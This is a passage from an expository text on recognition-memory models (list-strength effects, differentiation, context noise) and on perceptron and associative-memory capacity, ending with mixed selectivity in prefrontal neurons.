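familiarity = p · (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + …) / N.

This is the calculation for reading one item out of a sum, with a strength for each item. TODAM stores pairs of words by adding their convolution to the same vector. CHARM (composite holographic associative recall model), which Janet Metcalfe Eich published in the same year, also adds convolved pairs into one vector. The matrix model of Humphreys, Bain and Pike (1989) instead adds up the products of each word's pattern and a pattern for the context in which the person studied the word. These products are like Smolensky's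 role–filler bindings.

Other models keep a separate trace of each experience and add up the similarities only at retrieval. In Gillund and Shiffrin's 1984 version of SAM (search of associative memory), each trace contributes the strength of its link to the context multiplied by the strength of its link to the probe. Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2 compares features, which are +1 or −1. A trace stores some of a word's features and has 0 for the rest. Its similarity to the probe, S, is the number of matching features minus the number of mismatching ones, divided by the number of features that are not 0 in both. Then

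familiarity = S₁³ + S₂³ + S₃³ + …

Suppose each word has 20 features and a person has studied four words, storing 14 features of each. A studied word matches its own trace on all 14, so S is 14/20, or 0.7. Any similarity between that word and the other three traces is accidental.

| Trace | Studied word: S | S³ | New word: S | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
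| 3 | −0.1 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.351 | 0.6 | 0.042 |

Cubing makes the studied word more than eight times as familiar as the new one, rather than one and a half times. For a list of 32 such words with random features, cubing raises d′ from about 0.66 to about 2.6.

If MINERVA 2 did not cube the similarities, it could add the traces before or after comparing them with the probe and get the same result, because p·x₁ + p·x₂ equals p·(x₁ + x₂). But the cubes cannot be calculated from the sum of the vectors, so MINERVA 2 must store the traces separately. When it retrieves a pattern instead of a familiarity value, it weights the traces by the same cubes. Krotov and Hopfield's dense associative memory weights its patterns in the same way when n = 4.

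### Storing examples and learning a prototype

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, objected that models with separate traces seem to need unlimited storage and a way to search it all. They proposed a network that superposes experiences in its connection weights as it stores them. Each unit receives external input from outside its module and internal input from the module's other units. Once the activity has settled, the delta rule changes each weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity and the difference between the receiving unit's external and internal input. A pattern that the network already reproduces well changes the weights very little, whereas TODAM adds the whole vector again.

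Posner and Keele showed that people sometimes classify the prototype of a category more accurately than the examples they studied. A simple sum of the stored patterns can produce this effect. Suppose each example is a copy of the prototype with a random 20 percent of its +1s and −1s reversed. The prototype's overlap with each example is 0.6, but two examples overlap by only 0.36 on average. After ten examples, the prototype has a familiarity, or total overlap, of 6.0, compared with 4.2 for a studied example and 3.6 for a new one. The prototype scores highest, but the sum still contains some information about which examples the person studied.

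This does not show that human memory is a composite, because the three values are in the same order with MINERVA 2's cubes: 2.2, 1.4 and 0.5. Researchers therefore looked for evidence in how memories interfere with one another.

### Why strong competitors should impair recognition

In TODAM's equation, the familiarity of a studied word of strength s is s on average, and that of a new word is 0. Every other word on the list adds crosstalk with a variance of its squared strength divided by N. If everything else in memory adds noise with variance B, then

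d′ ≈ s / √(B + (sum of squared strengths on the list)/N).

Lengthening the list adds terms to the sum, and strengthening the words makes the terms larger. Suppose N = 200, the list has 32 words, weak words have strength 1, and strong words have strength 2. Let B be 0.16, the amount of noise that a list of weak words adds. The table gives d′ for pure lists, whose words all have the same strength, and for mixed lists, which are half weak and half strong.

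| List | Weak words | Strong words |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| Mixed | 1.34 | 2.67 |

In the list-strength effect, weak words do worse in a mixed list because their competitors are stronger, and strong words do better because their competitors are weaker. Doubling the length of the pure weak list should also produce a list-length effect, lowering d′ from 1.77 to 1.44.

The usual measure of the list-strength effect is the ratio of ratios, which is the ratio of strong to weak d′ in mixed lists divided by the same ratio in pure lists. In the example it is 1.58. More generally, if strengthening multiplies s by r, and the list supplies a proportion v of the noise when all its words are weak, then

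ratio of ratios = √(1 + (r² − 1)v).

A ratio of 1 means that the words on the list do not interfere with one another. SAM and MINERVA 2 use different equations but also predict a ratio above 1. In MINERVA 2, for example, repeating a word adds another trace, which adds noise.

### The list-strength experiments

Ratcliff, Clark and Shiffrin tested this prediction in 1990 by giving some words more study time or more repetitions. They found the expected effect in free recall, where people produce as many words from the list as they can. In recognition, the average effect across their experiments was close to zero. Criss and Koop (2015) write in *Differentiation in Episodic Memory* that psychologists took this result as a "death knell" for the global matching models.

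In these experiments, people might have used some of the time allotted to strong words to rehearse weak ones, which would hide a real effect. Single words had stayed on the screen for at least a second, long enough to allow this. Yonelinas, Hockley and Murdock (1992), in *Tests of the List-Strength Effect in Recognition Memory*, therefore showed words for only 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds. Thirty people each studied 12 lists of 30 words, and half of the lists were pure and half mixed.

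This time there was an effect. For words shown for 200 milliseconds, d′ was 0.98 in mixed lists and 0.84 in pure ones. For words shown for 50 milliseconds, it was 0.31 in mixed lists and 0.47 in pure ones. The ratio of ratios was 1.77. According to the formula above, the list would account for about a quarter of the noise when all its words are weak.

But the effect disappeared when another 30 people had to choose which of two words they had studied. Across all their experiments, Yonelinas and colleagues found a list-strength effect only in conditions that might encourage people to neglect the words shown most briefly and keep thinking about those shown for longer. That would make weak words weaker in mixed lists even if memories did not interfere with each other.

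### Does a longer list make recognition harder?

Many experiments had found lower accuracy for longer lists, which is surprising if strong competitors do no harm. Shiffrin, Huber and Marinelli (1995) tested the effects of the number and strength of competitors within a single list of words from many categories, so that people would be unlikely to change their criterion from one category to another. False alarms to new words increased with the number of studied words in the same category, but not with the strength of those words.

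Simon Dennis and colleagues argued that list-length effects have other causes when the words are unrelated. If each word appears for three seconds and the test follows immediately, the average word is two minutes old after an 80-word list but only 30 seconds old after a 20-word list. People may also pay less attention towards the end of a long list, or rehearse the words of a short list more. An experimenter can equalize the delays by adding three minutes of another task after the short list and testing only the first 20 words of the long one. Dennis and Humphreys (2001) found little or no effect of length with such controls. Dennis, Lee and Kinnell (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

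This does not conflict with the results for categories, because words in the same category are similar and their patterns should overlap more than those of random words. But accuracy also falls during a test, as if the test words interfered. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Murdock and Anderson in which accuracy fell by about 3 percent over the test when people chose between two words, and by 17 percent when they chose among six. They conclude that the decline depends on the number of words, not the number of trials or the passage of time. However, choosing among six words presumably takes longer than choosing between two, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the number of words from the effect of time.

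### Differentiation

Shiffrin, Ratcliff and Clark revised SAM in response to the list-strength results. In the new version, repeating a word strengthens its existing trace instead of creating another one, and a stronger trace is less similar to other words, an effect they called differentiation.

In 1997, Shiffrin and Steyvers made the idea more precise in REM (retrieving effectively from memory). For each trace, REM calculates how much more likely the stored features are if the trace came from the probe than if it came from another word. Familiarity is the average of these likelihood ratios. Suppose memory copies a feature correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise stores a random value, and that a particular value occurs in 40 percent of words. A match on this value multiplies the trace's ratio by (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.4, or 2.05. A mismatch multiplies it by 0.3.

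A weak trace with three features that all match has a ratio of 2.05³, or 8.6, and a strong trace with six matching features has a ratio of 74. For an unrelated word that matches a third of the features, the weak trace has a ratio of 0.18 and the strong one 0.034. Strengthening a trace therefore makes its own word more familiar and most other words slightly less so. A longer list still adds traces that may match by accident, so REM predicts a list-length effect without a list-strength effect.

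In free recall, by contrast, people have no probe word and must rely on the context, which every trace on the list shares, so strong traces can crowd out weak ones. Criss and Koop report that Malmberg and Shiffrin found that this effect depends on how the words are strengthened. Repeating a word, which should add context information each time, produced a list-strength effect, but studying a single presentation for longer or more deeply did not.

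Murnane and Shiffrin (1991), in *Word repetitions in sentence recognition*, tested the assumption that repetitions update a single trace. They found a list-strength effect when words were repeated in different sentences, which should create separate traces, but not when whole sentences were repeated. Spaced repetitions of single words also produced the effect in one of the 1990 experiments. In a doctoral thesis, Ensor explains this with a version of REM that updates a trace only if the person recognizes the repetition and otherwise stores a new one. These results suggest that the effect depends on whether repetition creates new traces, but allowing for both possibilities makes differentiation harder to refute.

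### Mirror effects and the spread of familiarity

People make more hits and fewer false alarms after a list of strong words than after a list of weak words, a pattern called the strength-based mirror effect. The original global matching models instead predict more false alarms, because strong words add noise. Criss (2010) explains that these models can produce the observed decrease only if people adopt a stricter criterion after a strong list. Differentiation predicts the decrease without a change of criterion, because new words match strong traces less well than weak ones.

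Criss tried to separate the two explanations by asking people to rate, from 1 to 20, the evidence that they had studied each word. New words received lower ratings after strong lists. Changing the proportion of studied words in the test made people more or less willing to say "yes", but did not affect the ratings. In another experiment, she fitted response times and choices with a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. Strengthening the list changed how fast the evidence accumulated, but not its starting point.

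Criss and Koop regard these findings as compelling evidence for differentiation, but ratings and rates of accumulation may also reflect how people judge the evidence. Later experiments found that the mirror effect depends on whether people can tell which test words are from the weak condition and which are from the strong. This favours a change of criterion, since the strength of the traces does not depend on that knowledge.

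Word frequency also produces a mirror effect, in which people make more hits and fewer false alarms for rare words than for common ones. In REM, this effect comes from rare features, which are more informative. A match on a value found in only 5 percent of words multiplies the likelihood ratio by 14, compared with 2 for a more common value, and rare values match by accident less often.

Familiarity also varies more for studied words than for new ones. Researchers measure this by plotting hits against false alarms as people become more or less willing to say "yes". If familiarity is normally distributed and both rates are expressed in standard deviations, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for new words divided by that for studied words. Experiments have found a slope of about 0.8, regardless of how strongly the words were learned. Ratcliff, McKoon and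 Tindall (1994), in *Empirical generality of data from recognition memory receiver-operating characteristic functions*, examined the slope by varying study time, list length, word frequency and category membership.

A constant slope of 0.8 is a problem for both kinds of model. TODAM predicts a slope close to 1, because almost the same crosstalk affects studied and new words. In MINERVA 2, the number of stored features varies from word to word, and cubing magnifies this variation for strong words. On a mixed list of 32 words with 20 features each, if memory stores each feature with a probability of 0.3 for weak words and 0.7 for strong ones, the slope should be about 0.95 for weak words and 0.56 for strong ones.

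### Interference from before the list

Differentiation explains why the words on a list might not interfere more as they grow stronger. Another explanation is that they hardly interfere at all. Annis, Malmberg and colleagues (2013) distinguish item noise, which comes from other studied items, from context noise, which comes from other contexts where a person has encountered the test word.

Dennis and Humphreys (2001) proposed BCDMEM (the bind cue decide model of episodic memory), in which all noise comes from context. The test word retrieves a composite of the contexts in which it has occurred, and the person compares this composite with the context of the study list. In the model, the number and strength of the other words on the list have no effect. Common words have occurred in more contexts, which add more noise, so the model also predicts the mirror effect for word frequency.

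Osth and Dennis (2015) used a form of global matching in which every stored memory adds the product of its context match and its item match to the total. This gives one source of signal and three of noise, and they estimated how much each source contributes.

| Stored memory | Context matches | Item matches | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test word on this list | Yes | Yes | Signal |
| Other words on this list | Yes | No | Item noise |
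| Test word on earlier occasions | No | Yes | Context noise |
| Other words on earlier occasions | No | No | Background noise |

They fitted the model to ten sets of data on item recognition and memory for pairs. Item noise was small at most, and there was almost none for single words and pictures of scenes. Background noise was the largest source for nearly all materials, although context noise was about equally large for common words. These estimates depend on the model, which has no differentiation and so can explain the absence of a list-strength effect only by low item noise.

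Unrelated memories from unrelated contexts cause the most interference because there are so many of them. Suppose a person has 100,000 earlier memories, and the context of each overlaps with that of the list by 0.1. Each adds a hundredth of the variance that a list word adds, so together they add as much noise as 1,000 list words. A list of 32 weak words then supplies only about 3 percent of the noise. Doubling the strength of the words gives a ratio of ratios of about 1.05, and doubling the length of the list lowers d′ by about 1.5 percent, and both effects would be very hard to detect.

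The list-strength results therefore count against a composite that is empty at the start of each list, but not against composite storage in general. Murdock and Kahana had defended TODAM in a similar way in 1993, by assuming that the list adds to a memory that already contains a great deal. The drawback of this defence is that something other than crosstalk must explain any substantial list-length effect for unrelated words.

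Osth and colleagues (2018), in *The list strength effect in source memory*, extended the 2015 model to tests in which people also report the source of each word. In one experiment, source judgments showed a list-strength effect, but not when only recognized words were compared. In the model, this difference arises because people guess the source of words they fail to recognize.

### When the effect runs backwards

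Recent experiments suggest that the effect of list strength on recognition is sometimes the reverse of the original prediction. Caplan and Guitard (2025), in *Inverted list-strength effects in recognition*, gave people 500 milliseconds to study each weak word and two seconds for each strong one, in lists of 32. In all six groups, with 417 people in the main analysis, the difference in d′ between strong and weak words was larger in pure lists than in mixed ones. It made no difference whether a strong word stayed on the screen, gave way to a blank screen or a row of symbols, or appeared three times in quick succession. Ratcliff, Clark and Shiffrin had also found an inverted effect in one of their experiments, but suspected measurement error because the average effect was near zero.

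Item noise should produce the opposite result, and models without item noise should produce no effect. Differentiation can produce an inverted effect by reducing false alarms after pure strong lists. But Caplan and Guitard found that people also had fewer hits for weak words in pure lists than in mixed ones, which the usual form of differentiation does not predict.

They tested six versions of a model in which people attend to only some features of a word. Shallow features, such as spelling, are similar across many words, while deep features, such as meaning, differ more. Only one version reproduced the order of all the hit and false-alarm rates. In their preferred interpretation, the mixture of strong and weak words on a list affects how many deep features people consider during the test, and people also adjust their criterion. Most memory models could include such a process. The ratio of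 ratios would then no longer measure crosstalk alone, because the probe would change with the list.

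## How many classifications one linear unit can learn

A recognition test requires a yes or no answer for each word. In a composite model such as TODAM, the answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are the studied patterns added together. Hopfield's network sets its weights in a similar way. Other weights might work better, so the capacities of these models do not show how much a unit could learn in principle.

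The perceptron is the simplest unit that gives yes-or-no answers. It outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its N inputs is positive and −1 if the sum is negative. A threshold counts as one more weight, attached to an input that is always 1. A dichotomy of P patterns assigns each pattern to one of two classes, +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴾ dichotomies. A perceptron can realize a dichotomy if some choice of weights gives the right output for every pattern, which requires a plane through the origin that separates the two classes.

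### Counting dichotomies one pattern at a time

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the dichotomies a perceptron can realize. Researchers usually cite his 1965 paper for this result. He assumed the patterns are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who generalized it.

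Let L(P, N) be the number of dichotomies of P patterns that a perceptron with N weights can realize. When a new pattern is added, some of these dichotomies have a separating plane that passes exactly through it. Tilting that plane slightly can put the new pattern on either side without moving any other pattern across, so each of these dichotomies becomes two. For every other dichotomy, all the separating planes have the new pattern on the same side, so it remains one.

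The new total is therefore L(P, N) plus the number of dichotomies that doubled. As Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, forcing a plane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, which is equivalent to projecting the patterns into a space with one dimension fewer. The number that doubled is thus L(P, N−1), and

L(P+1, N) = L(P, N) + L(P, N−1).

A single pattern can have either label, so L(1, N) = 2. With a single weight, the only choice is its sign, so L(P, 1) = 2. Each remaining entry in the table is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry above and to the left.

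| Patterns (P) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 64 |

The same additions produce Pascal's triangle, which leads to the general formula

L(P, N) = 2·Σ C(P−1, i), for i from 0 to N−1,

where C(P−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from P−1. For four patterns and three weights, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

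The strings *wig*, *leg*, *weg* and *lig* are an example of this case. Their patterns span only three dimensions, because the patterns for *wig* and *leg* add up to the same vector as those for *weg* and *lig*. A readout unit can realize 14 of their 16 dichotomies. The exceptions are the one Hinton and colleagues chose, which separates *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*, and its reverse.

### Why the limit is two patterns per weight

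Dividing L(P, N) by 2ᴾ gives the probability that a perceptron can realize a dichotomy chosen at random. This equals the probability of getting at most N−1 heads in P−1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N, there are 2N−1 tosses, so either heads or tails, but not both, must come up at most N−1 times. The two cases are equally likely, so the probability is one half. For example, a perceptron with three weights can realize 32 of the 64 dichotomies of six patterns.

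If the number of patterns P is no larger than the number of weights N, a perceptron can realize every dichotomy. The fraction it can realize falls towards zero as P/N rises past 2, and the fall is steeper in larger perceptrons. With 10 weights, a perceptron can realize 59 percent of the dichotomies of 19 patterns and 41 percent of those of 21. With 1,000 weights, it can realize about 99 percent for 1,900 patterns and 1.5 percent for 2,100. Cover also showed that when randomly labelled patterns are added one at a time, a perceptron can learn 2N of them on average before no choice of weights classifies them all correctly.

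This limit is on how many classifications a unit can learn, not how many features can be present together. In the earlier example of 1,000 units and a codebook of 10,000 items, a readout unit can tell whether its item is present for nearly all of the roughly 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten. It can classify far more than 2,000 patterns in this case because the correct answers follow a simple rule that suits its weights. If the sets were labelled at random, the unit could learn only about 2,000 of them. Conversely, a population whose patterns allow 2,000 arbitrary classifications may still be unable to represent two of those patterns at once.

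Learning many labels also does not determine how the unit will classify a new pattern. The new pattern is ambiguous if some of the weights that fit the old labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. This happens for the dichotomies that doubled in the derivation, which make up a proportion L(P, N−1)/L(P, N) of the realizable dichotomies. In a large perceptron this proportion stays close to 1 until P reaches 2N, then falls to a half at 3N and a tenth at 11N. Cover concluded that it is misleading to expect a large number of training patterns to determine the new pattern's class when labels are random.

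The limit depends on the number of adjustable weights, not on the shape of the boundary between the classes. A perceptron with 100 inputs and a threshold has 101 weights and a limit of 202 patterns. If it also receives the squares and pairwise products of its inputs, it has 5,151 weights and a limit of 10,302, and it separates the classes with a curved surface instead of a plane. Conjunctive units such as those for *wi* and *le* also help because they add adjustable weights. Neuroscientists have since applied this reasoning to the dimensionality of activity in the prefrontal cortex.

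### Learning with a safety margin

Cover's count includes dichotomies that work so narrowly that a slight change in the input could reverse the output. Gardner (1987) instead fixed one random set of labelled patterns and calculated how much of the space of possible weights classifies all of them correctly. Her method, which she extended in 1988, can also require a safety margin.

Suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1, so that every choice of weights is a point on a sphere, and suppose each input is +1 or −1 at random. Each pattern rules out the half of the sphere that gives it the wrong label. To require a margin κ, Gardner counted only weights for which the sum is on the correct side of zero by at least κ, which rules out more than half. The capacity α_c(κ) is the ratio P/N at which the remaining part of the sphere typically vanishes. It is given by

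1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t+κ)²·e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt.

With random weights, a pattern's sum has a standard deviation of 1 and often falls short of the required margin. The integral is the average square of this shortfall, which counts as zero for patterns that already meet the margin. The perceptron therefore reaches its limit when the squared shortfalls of all P patterns add up to N.

With κ = 0, the integral covers half of a Gaussian curve with variance 1, so it equals ½ and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. With κ = 1, the integral is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.92, so the capacity is about 0.52.

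| Margin (κ) | Average squared shortfall | Capacity (P/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 4.99 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

A margin protects against errors in the input. If 1 percent of the inputs have the wrong sign at random, a sum that was 1 averages 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the output is almost never wrong. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, proposed maximizing the margin for this reason. Their algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly finds the pattern whose sum, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), is smallest. It adds a small multiple of that pattern, also multiplied by its label, to the weights. It stops when the product of sum and label exceeds a target for every pattern. They proved that the margin approaches its maximum as the target increases.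 Simulations with their algorithm confirmed Gardner's formula.

When P = 0.1N, Hopfield's rule gives the patterns an average margin of √10, or about 3.2. The margins vary with a standard deviation of 1, so a few are negative, which accounts for the error rate of 0.08 percent given earlier for this load. The best weights have a slightly lower average margin, but they give every pattern a margin of at least 3.0.

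### What the replica method assumes

To find the typical size of the remaining part of the sphere, Gardner needed to average the logarithm of its size over random patterns, which is hard to do directly. The replica method instead averages the nth power of the size, as if n copies of the perceptron had to learn the same patterns. It then extrapolates from whole numbers of copies to n = 0, a step with no general mathematical justification.

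Gardner also assumed replica symmetry, meaning that the weights of every pair of copies overlap by the same amount. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived her results without copies, by working out the effect of adding one pattern or one weight to a large perceptron. He showed that replica symmetry amounts to assuming that, across the set of solutions, different weights are only weakly correlated, and so are the margins of different patterns.

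These assumptions are plausible when weights can vary continuously and κ is at least zero, because the solutions then form a single region without gaps or dents. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved that Gardner's formula is correct in this case. If κ is negative, which allows the unit to get patterns slightly wrong, the region can have gaps or dents, and their proof does not apply.

### A ceiling for associative memories

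Each unit in a Hopfield network is a perceptron. Its inputs are the activities of the other units, and its correct output is its own value in the stored pattern. A pattern is stable only if every unit classifies it correctly. If the connections between two units can differ in each direction, each unit can learn separately, so the best weights make up to 2N random patterns stable. Requiring the two connections to be equal cannot raise this limit. *A three-threshold learning rule approaches the maximal capacity of recurrent neural networks* (2015) therefore describes Gardner's result of 2N as the maximum over all learning rules, compared with 0.138N for Hopfield's rule.

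The gap wastes less capacity than it seems to. At 2N patterns the margin is zero, so a single wrong unit in the cue can cause an error, and a memory that cannot correct errors in its cue is of little use. Requiring a margin of 1 already lowers the limit to 0.52N.

The ceiling also assumes that the network must reproduce each pattern exactly. *Efficiency of local learning rules in threshold-linear associative networks* (Schönsberg, Roudi and Treves, 2020) studied units whose activity is graded above a threshold. With simple Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, networks of these units came closer to Gardner's limit than networks of on/off units and could exceed it. They did so largely by retrieving patterns sparser than the ones stored.

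Dense associative memories exceed 2N in another way, by adding connections. If each unit receives the product of every pair of other units, it has about N²/2 weights and could learn at most about N² patterns. With 1,000 units, this limit is about a million patterns, while Krotov and Hopfield's formula gives about 24,000 for perfect recall.

### Sparse outputs

These limits are for labels that are equally often +1 and −1. Gardner found that capacity increases when patterns are biased towards one value. To see why, suppose the output should be +1 for only a fraction f of the patterns and the threshold can be adjusted. With a high threshold, the unit classifies most of the −1 patterns correctly before any learning, but the shortfalls for the few +1 patterns are larger. The table gives the limits with no margin when the threshold minimizes the average squared shortfall.

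| Fraction of +1 outputs (f) | Best threshold | Capacity (P/N) | Bits learned per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 119 | 1.4 |

The unit learns many more classifications, but each one carries less information, so the total information falls slightly. As f approaches zero, the limits approach N/(2f·ln(1/f)) patterns and 0.72 bits per weight, the same as for the rule that subtracts each unit's average activity. No learning rule can therefore do much better than that simple one for extremely sparse patterns. They approach these values slowly, and with one active output in a thousand, the formula gives 72N patterns while the true maximum is 119N.

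### Weights of only +1 or −1

If each weight must be +1 or −1, a perceptron with N weights has only 2^N possible sets of weights. Each random pattern rules out half of the remaining sets on average, so the average number left after P patterns is 2^(N−P). This falls below 1 when P exceeds N, so the capacity cannot exceed one pattern per weight. The actual limit is lower, because a few unusual sets of patterns leave very many solutions and raise the average far above the typical number.

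For binary weights, Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation gave a capacity P/N of 4/π, or about 1.27, which is impossible. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, dropped the assumption that all replicas overlap equally and obtained 0.83. A rough geometric argument supports their result. With continuous weights, the solutions occupy a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of the sphere at about P = 0.85N. The sphere contains 2ᴺ points whose weights are all of equal size, so about one of those points should still be a solution.

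A perceptron at this limit learns 0.83 bits per one-bit weight, compared with 0.69 bits per on/off connection in Willshaw's network. Simple rules do much worse on dense patterns. For example, keeping only the signs of Hopfield's weights gives a capacity of about 0.1.

The prediction was very hard to confirm. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist below the predicted limit with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the perceptron grows. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) and later work on how sharp the transition is raised that probability to near certainty. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that there are no solutions above the limit. But Ding and Sun's proof and Huang's each relied on an unproved condition about the maximum of an explicit function, supported only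 by ordinary numerical calculations.

Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, reports a computer-assisted proof of both conditions using interval arithmetic, which bounds every rounding error. The proof places the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Shmalo notes that nobody has yet independently reproduced or peer-reviewed it. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, nevertheless already treat the prediction as confirmed.

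Even below the limit, a learning rule may be unable to find the solutions. Gong and Li proved that nearly every solution is isolated, so that reaching another one means changing at least a fixed fraction of the weights. This holds however few patterns per weight there are, as long as their number grows in proportion to N. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that algorithms whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly cannot reliably find such solutions. Continuous weights avoid this obstacle, because the ordinary perceptron learning rule finds a solution with a positive margin whenever one exists.

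### From points to manifolds

In the problems so far, each label belongs to one pattern, but an object produces a different pattern from every angle, and a useful readout unit must give them all the same label. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) describes the set of patterns for one object as a manifold, a continuous surface in the space of activity. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended Gardner's calculation from points to manifolds of any shape. *Neural population geometry* (2021) defines manifold capacity as the largest number of manifolds per neuron that a plane can separate when each manifold has a random label.

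In a simple case, the perceptron classifies balls with random centres and directions. Each ball has D dimensions and a radius R, measured as a fraction of the distance from the origin to its centre. Moving from the centre to the worst point in the ball lowers the perceptron's sum by about R√D. If the balls are small and have many dimensions, each ball behaves like a point that requires a margin of R√D. Balls of 100 dimensions with a radius of 0.1 require a margin of 1, so the perceptron can classify only about 0.52N of them instead of 2N.

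When the balls are very large, the perceptron can keep a whole ball on one side only if its weighted sum hardly changes along any of the ball's D directions. Each ball therefore imposes D constraints, so P balls leave N − PD free weights, which can learn 2(N − PD) labels. Setting this equal to P gives a capacity of P/N = 2/(2D + 1), or about one ball per 100 neurons when D is 100. For irregular shapes, Chung and colleagues replace R and D with an effective radius and dimension that depend on which points of each shape lie closest to the separating plane.

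## Neurons that respond to mixtures of task variables

When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40 percent of randomly sampled neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that if each neuron served only one task, a monkey would run out of neurons after learning two or three tasks. They think many of these neurons have several functions, and call this property mixed selectivity, which means that a neuron's activity depends on more than one of the variables in an experiment.

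Experimenters often found neurons with mixed selectivity confusing and concentrated on neurons with simpler responses. Cover's count of dichotomies suggests that mixed selectivity could be useful, because a readout unit can learn more classifications when activity patterns span more dimensions. Whether mixed selectivity adds dimensions depends on how the neurons combine the task variables.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear

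*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical animal that hears a low or high tone in one of two contexts. The context determines whether correct choices to the left or to the right earn a larger reward. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four neurons in such a task.

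| Selectivity | Low tone, left context | Low tone, right context | High tone, left context | High tone, right context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (tone) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Pure (context) | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The linear mixed neuron adds 10 spikes for a high tone and 5 for the right context, whatever the value of the other variable. The tone affects the nonlinear mixed neuron's firing only in the right context.

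Suppose a readout neuron must compute the exclusive-or of the two variables, firing for a low tone in the right context and a high tone in the left context but not in the other two conditions. The first three neurons cannot support this, for the same reason that single-letter units cannot separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*. For example, the linear mixed neuron's rates in the two conditions where the readout should fire add up to 25, and so do its rates in the two where it should not.

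The nonlinear neuron lets the readout solve the problem. If the readout gives each pure neuron a weight of 1 and the nonlinear neuron a weight of −2, its input is 0, 10, 10 and 0 in the four conditions, and a threshold of 5 separates the middle two conditions from the others. Nonlinear mixed selectivity is therefore a form of conjunctive coding.

The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the number of axes needed to specify their positions. With only the first three neurons, the patterns for the four conditions lie in a plane. Adding the nonlinear neuron moves one pattern out of the plane, so the four patterns form the corners of a tetrahedron. A second neuron with the same response would not add another dimension, so a population needs diverse nonlinear responses for high dimensionality.

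Kaufman and colleagues note that the label "mixed" depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. A neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward is mixed with respect to those variables, but might be pure with respect to the value of an action. Dimensionality does not depend on this choice, because it is a property of the neural activity patterns.

### Counting dimensions in the prefrontal cortex

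In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues measured the dimensionality of activity in 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four objects and then, after a delay, one of the remaining three. After another delay, they did one of two memory tasks. In the recognition task, they released a bar when a test sequence matched the one they had seen. In the recall task, three objects appeared on the screen, and the monkeys looked at the two they had seen in the order they had seen them. The four first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

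There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to divide 24 conditions into two classes. The researchers estimated how many of these classifications a linear readout could perform on trials not used to train it, and defined dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of that number, so the maximum is 24. Neurons with pure selectivity can provide at most eight dimensions: three for each object, one for the task and one for the readout's threshold. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity gave fewer than eight during the second delay, while the recorded responses reached 24.

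For populations larger than 237 neurons, the researchers created extra neurons by swapping the objects' labels in the recorded responses. For example, a neuron's response to object A might become the new neuron's response to object B. They checked that this did not add dimensions artificially, but the method assumes that unrecorded neurons respond in the same ways to other objects. They also combined neurons recorded at different times, which removes any noise the neurons shared.

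A local code with one neuron for each condition would also have 24 dimensions. The researchers ruled out such a code because the patterns were fairly dense and the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

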